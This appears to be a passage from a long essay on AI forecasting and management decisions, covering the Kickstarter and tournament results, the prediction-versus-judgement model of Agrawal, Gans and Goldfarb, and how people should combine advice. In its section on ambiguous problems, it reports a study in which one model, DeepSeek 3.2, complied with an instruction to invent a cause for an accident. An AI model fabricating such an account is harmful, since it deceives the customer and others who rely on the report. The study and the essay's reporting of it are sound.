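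The evidence on alternatives suggested by language models is mixed. Csaszar reports that experienced investors rated business plans written by a language model higher, on average, than plans entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up programme, though a high rating doesn't guarantee a successful business. Jessica Hullman, who also contributed to the debate in Chatterji and colleagues, cites several studies in which language models' ideas were less novel and more incremental than people's. Using the same software at every step is also risky, because if it omits product recalls when describing the problem, it may omit them again when modelling the scenarios.

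### Thirty Kickstarter ventures

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde tested the last step, choosing among options. In autumn 2025 they took 30 American technology projects that were still collecting pledges on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to proposed products, and asked models and people which would raise the most. Every project had started after all the models' training data ended, and they uploaded the predictions to a public archive before the results were known. Models and people read the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out the product's name and the amount raised so far.

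Nineteen language models each compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. The researchers recruited managers online and excluded those who seemed to be using AI or not paying attention. The remaining 346 managers made three comparisons each, which the researchers combined into a single ranking. Three investors, all current or recent MBA students with experience in finance or consulting, ranked the projects on paper, on camera and without software.

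The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Ranking | Rank correlation with funds raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Picking the best of 19 models after seeing the results overstates how well AI would do for someone who had to choose a model in advance. But the 19 models' average correlation was about 0.51, still higher than the best investor's. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 more projects, the models' correlations were somewhat lower, and many of the same models were near the top.

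With only 30 projects, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily be luck, so the managers' ranking was not clearly better than a random one. The best model's lead over the managers had a p-value of 0.001, so a gap that large would be very unlikely if the two were equally good. Its lead over the best investor had a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The test is good evidence that the best models beat ordinary managers at this task, and weaker evidence that they beat a skilled investor.

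The managers did much better on a measure closer to an investor's interests. Pledges ranged from $10 to almost $482,000, and most of the money went to a few projects. The managers' five highest-ranked projects raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's choices and an expected 19% for a random choice. The managers misjudged many mediocre projects, but those mistakes involved little money.

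The researchers also combined the best investor's ranking with the best model's, but the combined ranking had a correlation of 0.67, lower than the model's alone. A manager might still add something in practice, because managers in a firm know things that aren't in a 500-word summary, and the test deliberately removed that advantage.

The models ranked the projects but did not give probabilities. From a ranking, the manager can learn that one product will probably do better than another, but not whether either has a better than 0.625 chance of good demand. The time horizon was also short, because Kickstarter campaigns last only a few weeks. Each product was new, but earlier campaigns provide a large class of comparable cases, so the setting is closer to ambiguity, or even risk, than to a market that nobody has seen before.

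### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasters in tournaments do give probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses two types of question. Dataset questions come from regularly updated statistics, such as share prices and economic figures. Market questions come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, and many concern one-off events. By May 2026, AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions. In July, a system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

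The institute called the overall result likely parity. The p-value for a difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was 0.41, and for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind it was between 0.14 and 0.16. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it. The human forecasts are the weakest part of the comparison, because the institute says extrapolating from the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

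Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result, though the company sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the matter. It argues that many market questions aren't novel. For example, someone with a sports database could estimate whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. It also suggests that some systems mostly copy market prices, noting that forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. Copying would matter a great deal to the manager, because the firm's private plans have no market price to copy. But copying can't explain the Kickstarter result, since the models there had no prices to copy either.

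Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a public competition that ended in September 2026. Hundreds of entrants had spent four months forecasting outcomes such as oil prices, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and restrictions on data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. However, the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. De Neufville, who has worked with an AI forecasting company, calls such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

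Metaculus, the forecasting website that runs the cup, also holds a stricter contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. The scores below are the bots' average points per question relative to the professionals, so a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
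| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) |

Wilson (2026) published the last of these figures on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points is much smaller than the variation in scores between questions. But four of the ten professionals finished above every individual bot, so the best people had an advantage. Most bots were much worse than the best ones, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A firm that buys a forecasting system should therefore ask for that system's record rather than rely on what AI in general can do.

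Together, the tournaments show that the best systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters on clearly worded questions that resolve within months. Many of these questions are about events with no close precedent, so "the situation is unique" is no longer a good enough reason for a manager to ignore a forecast.

### What a decision needs besides a forecast

Most tournament questions are about events that the forecasters can't influence. The manager wants to know what will happen if the firm launches. The essay that introduces the journal issue containing the strategy debate, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, sorts such questions into four levels, building on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation:

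1. What will happen if current trends continue?
2. What will happen if we take a familiar action?
3. What would happen if we did something that is new to us but resembles what others have done?
4. What new way of doing things would make a desired result possible?

A good answer to the first question can be a bad answer to the next. In the essay's example, analysts at the delivery company DoorDash might notice that people with discount coupons buy more often and decide to hand out more coupons. But some of those people would have bought anyway, and the coupons change the behaviour of only a certain group.

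The same problem can affect a perfectly calibrated forecast of the manager's launch. Suppose half the firm's products do well in tests, and 80% of those meet good demand, while only 40% of the others do. The firm normally launches 90% of the products that test well and 10% of the rest. The share of launched products that meet good demand is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. An outside forecaster who can't see the tests would be right to give a 0.76 chance of good demand if the firm launches its next product.

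Now suppose the manager sees that the forecast of 0.76 is above 0.625 and launches without checking the tests. The real chance of good demand is only 0.6, so the launch is worth 9.6 on average, less than the safe option. If the product did badly in tests, the launch is worth only 6.4. The forecast was correct for the launches the firm usually chooses, but became wrong when the manager used it to choose differently. Giving the forecaster the test results would solve the problem in this case, but a manager can't always say what information influenced past decisions.

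A track record may not reveal the mistake either, because nobody can score a forecast about a launch that never happened. If the firm launches only products that test well, a forecaster who gives the others a 0.1 chance of success and one who gives them 0.6 will get the same score. The firm could launch a few doubtful products at random to find out, but each would cost it 3.6 on average.

According to Hullman, the evidence that AI can predict the effects of actions is mixed. Language models predict well where data are stable and indicators are clear, and they have had some success in predicting human behaviour in restricted settings. They were better at noticing that one event usually comes before another than at identifying causes that carry over to a new setting. Some of the studies she cites date from 2023 and 2024, and current models may do better. For routine decisions such as advertising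 campaigns, a firm can run experiments and train a model on the results. She points out that for a decision that depends on innovation, it isn't clear what the correct answers for training would be.

Forecasts over long horizons are also harder to test. Metaculus evaluated 173 bots in spring 2026 on 297 questions that resolved between January and May, whereas a product launch may take years to pay off. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, tried a system that gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, a forecast that nobody will be able to score for many years.

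Small errors can also build up over a long period. Suppose a product succeeds only if a favourable regulation survives for eight years. If the regulation's yearly chance of surviving is 0.95, its chance of lasting all eight years is 0.66, and the manager should launch. If the yearly chance is 0.93, the eight-year chance falls to 0.56, and the manager should not. A tester would need around 500 resolved questions to tell those two yearly figures apart with reasonable confidence. A forecaster might also be right about each year but wrong about how one year affects the next.

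Developers can test a system's forecasts without waiting for the outcomes by giving it only the information available on some past date and asking it to forecast what came next. They must make sure the underlying model didn't learn the answer in training. Researchers at the University of Zurich have built language models trained only on texts from before a cutoff, such as 1913. Felin uses these models to support his view that AI only repeats the beliefs of its time, but researchers could also test that view by scoring the models' forecasts of the following decades. Such a test would still cover only one version of history, in which many forecasts made in 1913 would have gone wrong for the same reason, the First World War.

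### Unlisted outcomes and outcomes that people create

The test results contradict the strongest version of Felin's argument, that a language model "can say nothing useful about the future" beyond summarising what people say about it. The models in the Kickstarter test had never seen the products, and the best of them ranked 79% of the pairs correctly. The results fit a narrower version much better, because someone else had already invented the products and written the plans, and the models only had to evaluate them. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde accept that their test may not have required the kind of theorising that Felin and Holweg have in mind.

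Of the four problems that Townsend and colleagues identify, AI has made the clearest progress with ignorance. Telling the Future reports that one system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and searched Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans to answer tournament questions. The tournaments also include events that nobody has decided yet, so an undetermined outcome doesn't always prevent a reliable forecast. The tournaments provide much less evidence about how rivals react when they see the same forecasts, or about possibilities that nobody has thought of.

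Tournament questions specify the event and the deadline, so a forecaster can't lose points for failing to think of a product recall that no question mentioned. The manager can partly allow for unlisted events. Suppose the chance of good demand is 0.7, and the manager sets aside 0.05 of the remaining 0.3 for them. The launch is better than the safe option as long as such an event would cost less than 24 on average. The manager doesn't have to know what the event is, but does have to judge how bad it could be and whether 0.05 is enough, and tournament scores don't help with either judgement.

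Probabilities are harder to estimate for outcomes that the firm helps to create, such as Tesla's market for electric cars. In principle, software can estimate the chance of success of each plan the company might follow, but this requires answering questions at the higher levels of the causal ladder, and the company must first think of the plan. Felin and Holweg's argument is most convincing for these outcomes.

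Even so, a machine's probability for one part of a decision can be enough to settle the decision. Suppose the launch will succeed only if a regulator approves the product by June and customers then take to it. Approval is a typical tournament question, and a forecaster with a good record gives it a 0.9 chance. Customers' reaction depends partly on what the firm does, and the manager can only put the chance of a good one between 0.7 and 0.85. If that range already assumes approval, the chance that both happen is between 0.63 and 0.77. The whole range is above the 0.625 needed to justify a launch, so the manager should launch. If the forecaster had given approval a 0.8 chance, the range would have been 0.56 to 0.68, and the choice would have depended on the manager's own estimate of customers' reaction.

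## Prediction by the machine, valuation by the person

A forecast of 0.7 favours a launch only because the payoffs are 16, 10 and 0, and someone has to work out those payoffs. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) propose that the machine supply the probability of each state and the person supply judgement, by which they mean working out what each action is worth in each state. This narrow use of the word leaves out, for example, deciding how far to trust the forecast.

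They start from the claim that recent advances in AI are all advances in prediction, which they define as using information you have to produce information you don't have. Cheaper prediction changes the value of everything else that goes into a decision, so they ask which human skills become more valuable and which become less so.

### What a forecast leaves out

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, give the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. The choice would be easy if the bank knew whether the payment was fraudulent. When it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief.

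Suppose a bank earns 2 by approving an honest payment, loses 100 by approving a fraudulent one, and loses nothing by refusing a fraudulent one. If refusing an honest customer costs 5 in lost goodwill, the bank should approve whenever the chance of fraud is below about 6.5%. If it costs only 1, the limit is about 2.9%. With the same 5% forecast, a bank facing the higher cost should approve the payment and a bank facing the lower cost should refuse it. Neither bank could learn how much an annoyed customer matters from a better fraud forecast.

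Software may report that a mass on a liver scan has a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant, but somebody still has to weigh an unnecessary biopsy against a missed cancer. The economists point out that this may not be the radiologist's job, because a doctor involved later in the patient's care may know more about what each outcome would mean for the patient.

### The model with the manager's numbers

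The model has a safe option that pays S and a risky one that pays R in a good state and r in a bad one. The two states are equally likely. For the manager, S is 10, R is 16 and r is 0. Without a forecast, the launch has an expected payoff of 8, so the manager takes the safe option.

The machine reports the true state with probability e and otherwise reports nothing. If it reports good demand, the manager launches and gets 16. If it reports bad demand, the manager takes the safe 10. The two reports are equally likely, so the average payoff after a report is 13. The manager's expected payoff is therefore 13e + 10(1 − e), or 10 + 3e.

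Judgement enters through hidden attributes, facts that change the payoff of a successful launch and that people notice only by thinking hard about the case. Suppose there is a 0.25 chance of a hidden opportunity worth 8, such as a large customer who would buy the product for its whole workforce, and a 0.25 chance of a hidden cost of 8, such as lost sales of the firm's own best seller. The two never occur together and they cancel out on average, so a launch into good demand is still worth 16 to someone who can't spot them.

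Spotting an opportunity changes the decision only when the machine has reported nothing. If it has reported good demand, the manager will launch anyway, and if it has reported bad demand, the extra 8 won't be paid. With no report, a launch with a hidden opportunity is worth half of 24, or 12, which is 2 more than the safe option. The machine reports nothing with probability 1 − e, and an opportunity exists with probability 0.25, so the ability to spot opportunities adds 0.25 × 2 × (1 − e), or 0.5(1 − e).

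Spotting a hidden cost changes the decision only when the machine has reported good demand, because otherwise the manager would choose the safe option anyway. With the hidden cost, the launch would pay 16 − 8 = 8, so switching to the safe option gains 2. This gain requires a report, good demand and a hidden cost, which have probabilities of e, 0.5 and 0.25, so the ability to spot costs adds 0.25e to the expected payoff. Someone who spots every hidden attribute therefore expects 10 + 3e + 0.5(1 − e) + 0.25e.

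| Chance that the machine reveals the state (e) | Forecast alone | Added by spotting opportunities | Added by spotting costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 11.875 |
| 1 | 13 | 0 | 0.25 | 13.25 |

Better prediction makes spotting opportunities less valuable and spotting drawbacks more valuable. Judgement is worth something only when it changes what people do. Without a forecast, people play safe, so only good news can change their decision. A reliable forecast leads them to take more risks, and then only bad news can change it. As forecasts improve, a manager who is good at seeing promise that others miss therefore becomes less valuable, and a well-informed sceptic becomes more valuable.

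For someone who is equally good at spotting both, the effect depends on the payoffs. General judgement gains from better prediction only if S − r > 2(R − S), meaning that a failed launch loses more than twice as much as a successful one gains, compared with the safe option. In the manager's case a failure loses 10 and twice the gain is 12, so the condition fails. The value of general judgement falls from 0.5 to 0.25 as e rises from 0 to 1. If bad demand paid −3 instead of 0, a failure would lose 13 and the condition would hold. Launching on a hidden opportunity without a forecast would then be worth only 10.5, and the value of general judgement would rise from 0.125 to 0.25. (The paper's proof prints a value for spotting costs twice as large as its own payoff formula implies. The condition and the figures here follow the formula.)

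The machine's reports may also be wrong. In one example, a cautious tool reports on half of all launches and is always right, while a bold one reports on every launch but is right about good demand only 81% of the time. A manager who follows them blindly earns almost the same from each, 11.5 and 11.48. Spotting every hidden cost adds 0.125 to the first figure and 0.44 to the second. The gain is larger with the bold tool because cancelling a launch also avoids the chance that the report was wrong. Agrawal and colleagues prove a general version of this result for hidden attributes at least as large as the gap between R and r. A tool that reports more often but less reliably therefore becomes more worthwhile as people get better at spotting hidden costs.

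The model also assumes that human judgement is accurate. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, distinguishes between what judges know that is missing from the records and noise, such as their own fatigue or a defendant's manner. A manager whose judgement is noisy may see hidden costs that don't exist. When the machine always reveals the state, catching every real hidden cost adds 0.25, but wrongly cancelling a launch that has no hidden cost loses about 8.7 on average. A manager who imagines a cost in more than about 8% of those launches would do better to follow the machine every time.

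In a later model, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) uses "opportunity" differently. Its "opportunity judgement" is the ability to see the next worthwhile improvement to a piece of work, such as a product design, and better tools always make this ability more valuable. Suppose one designer has an 80% chance of finding each next improvement, a second has a 50% chance, and each stops at the first failure. The first designer averages four improvements and the second averages one. If a tool raises the net value of each improvement from 1 to 1.5, the first designer gains 2 and the second gains 0.5. Better tools don't always make "payoff judgement", the ability to choose the right action in a given state, more valuable, because people who have a good tool put in less effort of their own.

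### Attention and real authority

Managers usually have more decisions than they can examine closely. In their 2018 model, Agrawal and colleagues let the size of the hidden attributes vary between decisions and assume that a person gets worse at spotting the hidden costs in each decision as they monitor more of them.

Suppose the manager has two launches and the machine always reveals the state, so only hidden costs matter. In the first launch the hidden attributes have a size of 8, and catching every hidden cost is worth 0.25. In the second they have a size of 14, so a launch with a hidden cost pays 2, compared with 10 for the safe option, and catching every hidden cost is worth 1. If the manager watches only the second launch, they spot 80% of its hidden costs, which is worth 0.8. If they watch both, they spot 60% in each, which is worth 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75. The manager should leave the first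 launch to the machine, even though watching it would improve that decision by 0.15.

The manager still has formal authority over the first launch, which is the right to decide it, but the machine has real authority because its report determines what happens. The distinction comes from a 1997 paper by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole about bosses who can't check everything their subordinates tell them. The manager has stopped looking, for a good reason, but nobody has written a deferral rule that assigns the launch to the machine, and the firm's list of who decides what has not changed.

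Raising the stakes of one decision can increase the machine's real authority over another. Suppose the hidden attributes of the first launch had a size of 10, so that catching every hidden cost was worth 0.5. Watching both launches would then be worth 0.9, compared with 0.8 for watching only the second. If the second launch's hidden attributes then grew from 14 to 22, the value of catching its costs would double to 2. Watching both would be worth 1.5 and watching only the second 1.6, so the manager would stop watching the first launch even though nothing about it had changed. Better prediction, by contrast, can move the boundary in either direction.

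### When advice stops people from checking

Economists call this kind of behaviour rational inattention. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that, in this theory, people maximise their expected payoff minus the mental cost of taking in information, which theorists measure by how much uncertainty the information removes. In research on overreliance, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) similarly treats people as weighing the effort of verifying an AI's prediction against the benefit.

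Advice can therefore make decisions worse by leading people to skip a useful check. The regional trial reveals demand at a cost of 1. If the chance of good demand is 0.5, a manager without advice runs the trial, launches if demand is good and otherwise takes the safe option, for an average of 13 before the cost of the trial. Now suppose the manager has software whose predictions are right 95% of the time. When it predicts good demand, launching is worth 15.2 and running the trial first is worth 14.7, so the manager skips the trial. When it predicts bad demand, the manager takes the safe 10. The average is now 12.6, which is more than the 12 left after paying for the trial, so the manager is better off, but the decisions themselves are worse. This matters most when one person bears the burden of checking and another, such as a patient, lives with the result.

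Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, studied when advice can make decisions worse. They assumed that people can check as much or as little as they like, and that the cost of a check depends on how much uncertainty it removes, which isn't true of the price of a trial. They proved that advice never makes decisions worse on average when there are only two possible states, whatever the actions and payoffs, but that it can when there are three. Their example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may be at low risk, be severely ill, or have a condition that makes the treatment harmful. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to stop investigating when more tests would have been valuable. With four states, advice can also draw attention away from the distinctions that matter most.

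The guarantee doesn't cover the manager's problem, which has more than two states once hidden attributes count, since good demand with a hidden cost is different from good demand without one. Chen and colleagues also found that where harmful advice is possible, making advice more informative can lower decision quality before raising it. In the trial example, advice that is right 91% of the time lowers the average to about 12.3, and perfect advice restores it to 13. These theoretical results show that harm is possible, but not how common it is.

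### Keeping values out of the forecast

The proposed division also matters to people who build forecasting software. They can train it to estimate probabilities and let the user apply the payoffs afterwards, or build the payoffs into the training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares the two approaches.

The manager's threshold of 0.625 comes from a loss of 10 from launching into bad demand and a loss of 6 from missing good demand. To build these losses into the software, developers could give successes and failures weights of 6 and 10 during training and have it recommend a launch whenever the score is above 0.5. A true probability of 0.7 would become a score of 4.2/(4.2 + 3), or 0.58, so the decision would still be to launch.

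Training for plain probabilities and training weighted by preferences are equivalent only if the software learns equally well in both cases. Developers usually penalise complexity during training, which pulls the outputs towards the middle. With weighted training, launches with different chances of success may then end up with nearly the same score, and no later adjustment can separate them. Gans proves that training for plain probabilities is at least as good for every set of payoffs, provided that building in preferences makes extra information less valuable to the learning process. That condition can fail for some common weightings, so developers have to check it. Plain probabilities are also easier to reuse, because a firm that realises a failed launch would damage its brand can raise its threshold to 0.75 without retraining.

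Gans finds that the advantage can reverse when people have trouble using probabilities. If a manager is too busy to compare every forecast with the right threshold, software that already includes the payoffs may lead to better decisions. A person still values the outcomes, but in advance and for all the launches at once.

### When a machine predicts the judgement

In 2018 Agrawal and colleagues wrote that an AI had no way to work out a person's utility function, apart from some basic experiments in closed environments. But they asked what would happen once AI learned to predict human judgement. Each time a manager stops a launch because of a hidden cost, the software gains an example. With enough examples it can predict when such costs arise, and prediction replaces judgement. Digitopoly's *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016) described how this worked for self-driving cars.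 Instead of writing endless rules, developers recorded people driving and trained software to predict what a human driver would do.

The economists expected three obstacles to software learning people's judgement. People may refuse to share the data, workers may sabotage the training of software meant to replace them, and some events are too rare to learn from. For example, a manager who has perfect demand forecasts and considers two launches a year would stop one because of a hidden cost about every four years, which gives software few cases to learn from. But software can also learn from other people. Language models train on text in which many people explain what they value and why, so the 2018 claim now looks too strong.

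Machines could also take over the search for hidden costs. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) considers what would happen if evaluation became as cheap as prediction. (Jev is a model from TypeSafe AI that returns quick decisions with probabilities for other software to act on.) Hill distinguishes between prediction, evaluation against a criterion, judgement about which considerations matter, and authorisation to commit the firm's resources. The costs of these activities need not fall together. A firm that now checks a tenth of its transactions might check all of them, but the extra checks may add little. Hill cites a study in which nine leading language models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. If one check misses 40% of hidden costs, nine independent checks would miss almost none, but two would miss 16%.

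Predicting people's choices can also change them. In experiments reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people gave up a guaranteed reward in 26.7% of cases when an AI was predicting their choice, compared with 10.6% when there was no prediction. When human experts made the prediction, the figure was 36.6%. A manager who sees the software's prediction of their decision may therefore not decide independently, and the software is then trained on that decision.

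Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues argue that algorithms can be thought partners that help people reach the choice they would make after careful thought about all the available information. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that a language model only estimates which words are likely to come next and has no values or goals of its own. Even if that is right, a manager can still benefit from a model's good questions. The objection is stronger when software chooses the values by itself, because the software doesn't bear the consequences.

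### AI advice on ambiguous problems

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested how language models respond when managers haven't made their goals clear. In one of their 30 scenarios, a firm is about to launch an AI companion called Kai, and testers are becoming emotionally dependent on it. The firm's constitution prohibits features that create dependency, but a new investor demands as much daily use as possible. The product must also achieve "broad market adoption", which nobody has defined. The firm can expand aggressively, launch with limits and warnings, or require medical oversight.

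Each scenario contained three of four types of ambiguity: missing circumstances, vague definitions, conflicting statements and unclear wording. Four models released in 2025 had to name the three. Their picks were right between 83% and 96% of the time, though random picks would be right 75% of the time.

Three management academics then answered the clarifying questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made recommendations for the original, partly clarified and fully clarified versions. Another model scored the recommendations from 1 to 5. The score for respecting the firm's constraints rose from 3.15 with no clarification to 4.53 with full clarification. Some of that rise was expected because the answers added the constraints to the question. The score for how easy the advice was to carry out barely changed, so sounding practical was no evidence that a plan matched what the firm wanted. The scoring model's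 ranking of answers agreed fairly well with the average of 16 practising managers (a correlation of 0.715), but the managers hardly agreed with one another (0.158).

In Kai's case, the clarification put users' long-term health above the investor's demand. Gemini had recommended limits and warnings before receiving it, on the grounds that the constitution should override the investor, and so had in effect predicted the expert's judgement. This is only one scenario, and a written constitution makes that judgement easier to predict, but it suggests that a model can sometimes supply the valuation too.

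The researchers also gave the models bad instructions. One defined broad adoption as 100 users in the first month, for a product meant to relieve loneliness around the world. Only Claude 4.5 Sonnet, of the four models, objected. When told to invent a cause for an accident to satisfy a customer's deadline, three models refused and DeepSeek 3.2 complied. The test used one scenario for each type of bad instruction, and the models all date from 2025, so it is weak evidence of how often current models would do the same. Still, if people supply the values and the machine carries them out, somebody needs to check the values as well as the forecast.

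### Values that people form while deciding

MacLeod (2025), in *The Economics of Professional Decision-Making*, reaches a conclusion similar to Agrawal and colleagues'. He models the decisions of physicians and judges using Bewley's theory, in which a person with a range of probabilities may be unable to rank some options, and argues that human values are an essential input to the best choice. The manager's case suggests why, since probabilities from 0.5 to 0.8 don't settle the choice, so something else has to. MacLeod also says that some AI tools need to incorporate human values explicitly. Under his argument, then, a firm could build the values in beforehand instead of having a person supply them in each case.

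Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, reject that possibility. They distinguish judgement from "reckoning", which is calculation with data and rules fixed in advance. They think judgement needs imagination, empathy and attention to the particular situation, and that people discover which values are at stake while deciding. They quote the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote that "the standard of valuation is formed in the process of practical judgment". If so, turning values into payoffs for a machine to apply replaces judgement with reckoning. Their examples include the Covid pandemic, when some governments let infection rates and hospital capacity determine their measures, while others kept questioning the data and weighing the social and economic consequences.

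This objection seems weak for the bank approving its millionth card payment, because its staff have little left to learn about what a fraudulent payment costs. It is much stronger for Kai, because the firm has to decide whether heavy daily use is a success or a harm, and a forecast of "good demand" already assumes an answer. Moser and colleagues go further and argue that relying on algorithms is changing morality itself. For example, they point out that devices which track steps and sleep lead people to treat health as a set of numbers. They offer such examples as illustrations and do not measure how far people's values have changed.

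In *The Optimization Trap*, Jemielniak (2026) accepts that AI improves prediction but argues that it often makes organisations less rational. In his view, a rational organisation also notices when its categories no longer fit and asks whether its goals are worth pursuing. He describes four ways AI weakens this ability: a measurable target replaces the real goal, people defer to the system's output, standard categories strip away the details of a case, and precise answers discourage people from questioning the target. He replies directly to Agrawal and colleagues that better prediction helps when the environment is stable, the relevant variables are known and the objective is clear, and that many organisational decisions don't meet these conditions.

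His clearest evidence is a 2019 study of software that American health care providers used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted what patients would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on other equally ill patients, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. The manager could face the same problem if the software predicts first-month sales because the firm has good data on them. If it gives a 0.75 chance of a strong first month, but only 80% of products that start well keep selling and those that start badly never recover, the chance of lasting demand is 0.6, below the launch threshold of 0.625. Checking the forecasts against first-month sales would not reveal the mistake.

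Jemielniak collects evidence that each of these problems occurs, but he doesn't compare organisations with and without AI, so his claim that AI frequently makes them less rational remains unproven. People also chase the wrong targets, especially when their bonuses depend on first-month sales. His argument does point to a task that Agrawal and colleagues leave out. In their model the machine always predicts the state that matters, but in a real firm somebody has to choose what the machine should predict before there is any forecast to combine with the payoffs.

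## When advice of unknown quality improves a decision

Suppose the software predicts the right thing, lasting demand, and the manager has worked out the payoffs. The manager usually has some evidence too, perhaps from talking to customers. The value of the forecast then depends on what it adds to that evidence and on how much the manager knows about the forecast's quality.

### Advice of known reliability

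Suppose the manager estimates, from their own evidence, a 0.6 chance of good demand. The launch is then worth 9.6, so the manager would choose the safe option. The firm also has a tool that answers yes or no. From hundreds of similar launches, the firm knows that the tool answers yes for 80% of products that meet good demand and for 30% of those that don't.

The odds of good demand start at 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. A yes is 0.8/0.3 = 2.67 times as likely when demand is good as when it is not, so by Bayes' rule it raises the odds to 4, a probability of 0.8. A no multiplies the starting odds by 0.2/0.7, which lowers the probability to 0.3. The manager therefore launches after a yes, for an expected payoff of 12.8, and takes the safe 10 after a no. A yes comes 60% of the time, so the average payoff is 11.68, which is 1.68 more than without the tool.

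Economists call this gain the value of information. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* that the gain is never negative for someone who uses information perfectly, because that person can always ignore it. The gain can be zero, as with the base-rate forecaster, whose constant 60% forecast never changed the manager's decision.

Two sources can also be more useful together than separately. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and a piece of software each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from either one, considered on its own, means a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient and their mistakes are independent, the chance is 83.1%.

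### Advice that repeats what the manager knows

These calculations assume that the advice and the person's own evidence are independent once you know the truth, but often they aren't. If the manager's 0.6 came partly from how many test customers reordered, and the tool uses the same figures, moving to 0.8 counts the reorders twice. If the doctor and the software read the same X-ray and always agree, two flags still mean only a 6.5% chance of disease.

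Amin and colleagues measure this overlap as the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. They then study a person who treats the two sources as independent, a mistake called correlation neglect. Suppose someone estimating a quantity has an expected squared error of 0.5 alone, and a machine has half as much evidence as they do. If they add the machine's estimate as though it were independent, the error falls to 0.44 when the overlap is 0.25 but rises to 0.52 when the overlap is 0.75. Allowing correctly for the larger overlap would lower the error to 0.49, so the increase comes from the way the person uses the advice. In their model, treating the sources as independent still lowers the error if the overlap is below one half. Above that, it lowers the error only if the machine has enough evidence, and otherwise raises it.

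The manager may know how reliable each source is but not how much their errors overlap. Suppose 60% of products meet good demand, and the firm has both the yes-or-no tool and a sales team that backs 90% of good products and 50% of bad ones. Following the tool alone yields 11.68 on average, and following the team alone yields 11.24. If their errors are independent, launching only when both favour it yields 11.99. But if the team backs every bad product that the tool wrongly accepts, and the tool accepts every good product that the team rejects, the same rule yields 11.32, less than following the tool alone.

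De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) prove in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* that when there are two states and two actions, no rule has a better worst case than using the best single source. A manager who wants a guarantee should therefore follow the tool and ignore the sales team. This guarantee applies the same cautious standard as maxmin expected payoff, so a manager with some reason to think the two sources are independent may prefer to use both. With more than two actions, the best guarantee can come from using several sources, each for the comparison it is best at.

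### When the machine's accuracy is unknown

Often the manager doesn't know how reliable the machine is, because models change frequently and people use them on tasks where nobody has tested them. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask what a person must assume about a machine to be sure that using it will help.

In the basic model, the truth is a number, such as how far demand for a product will be above or below average. The person and the machine each receive a signal equal to a constant times the truth, plus random error. The truth and the errors are normally distributed. The person's signal is scaled so that it is their best estimate of the truth, and the person tries to minimize expected squared error.

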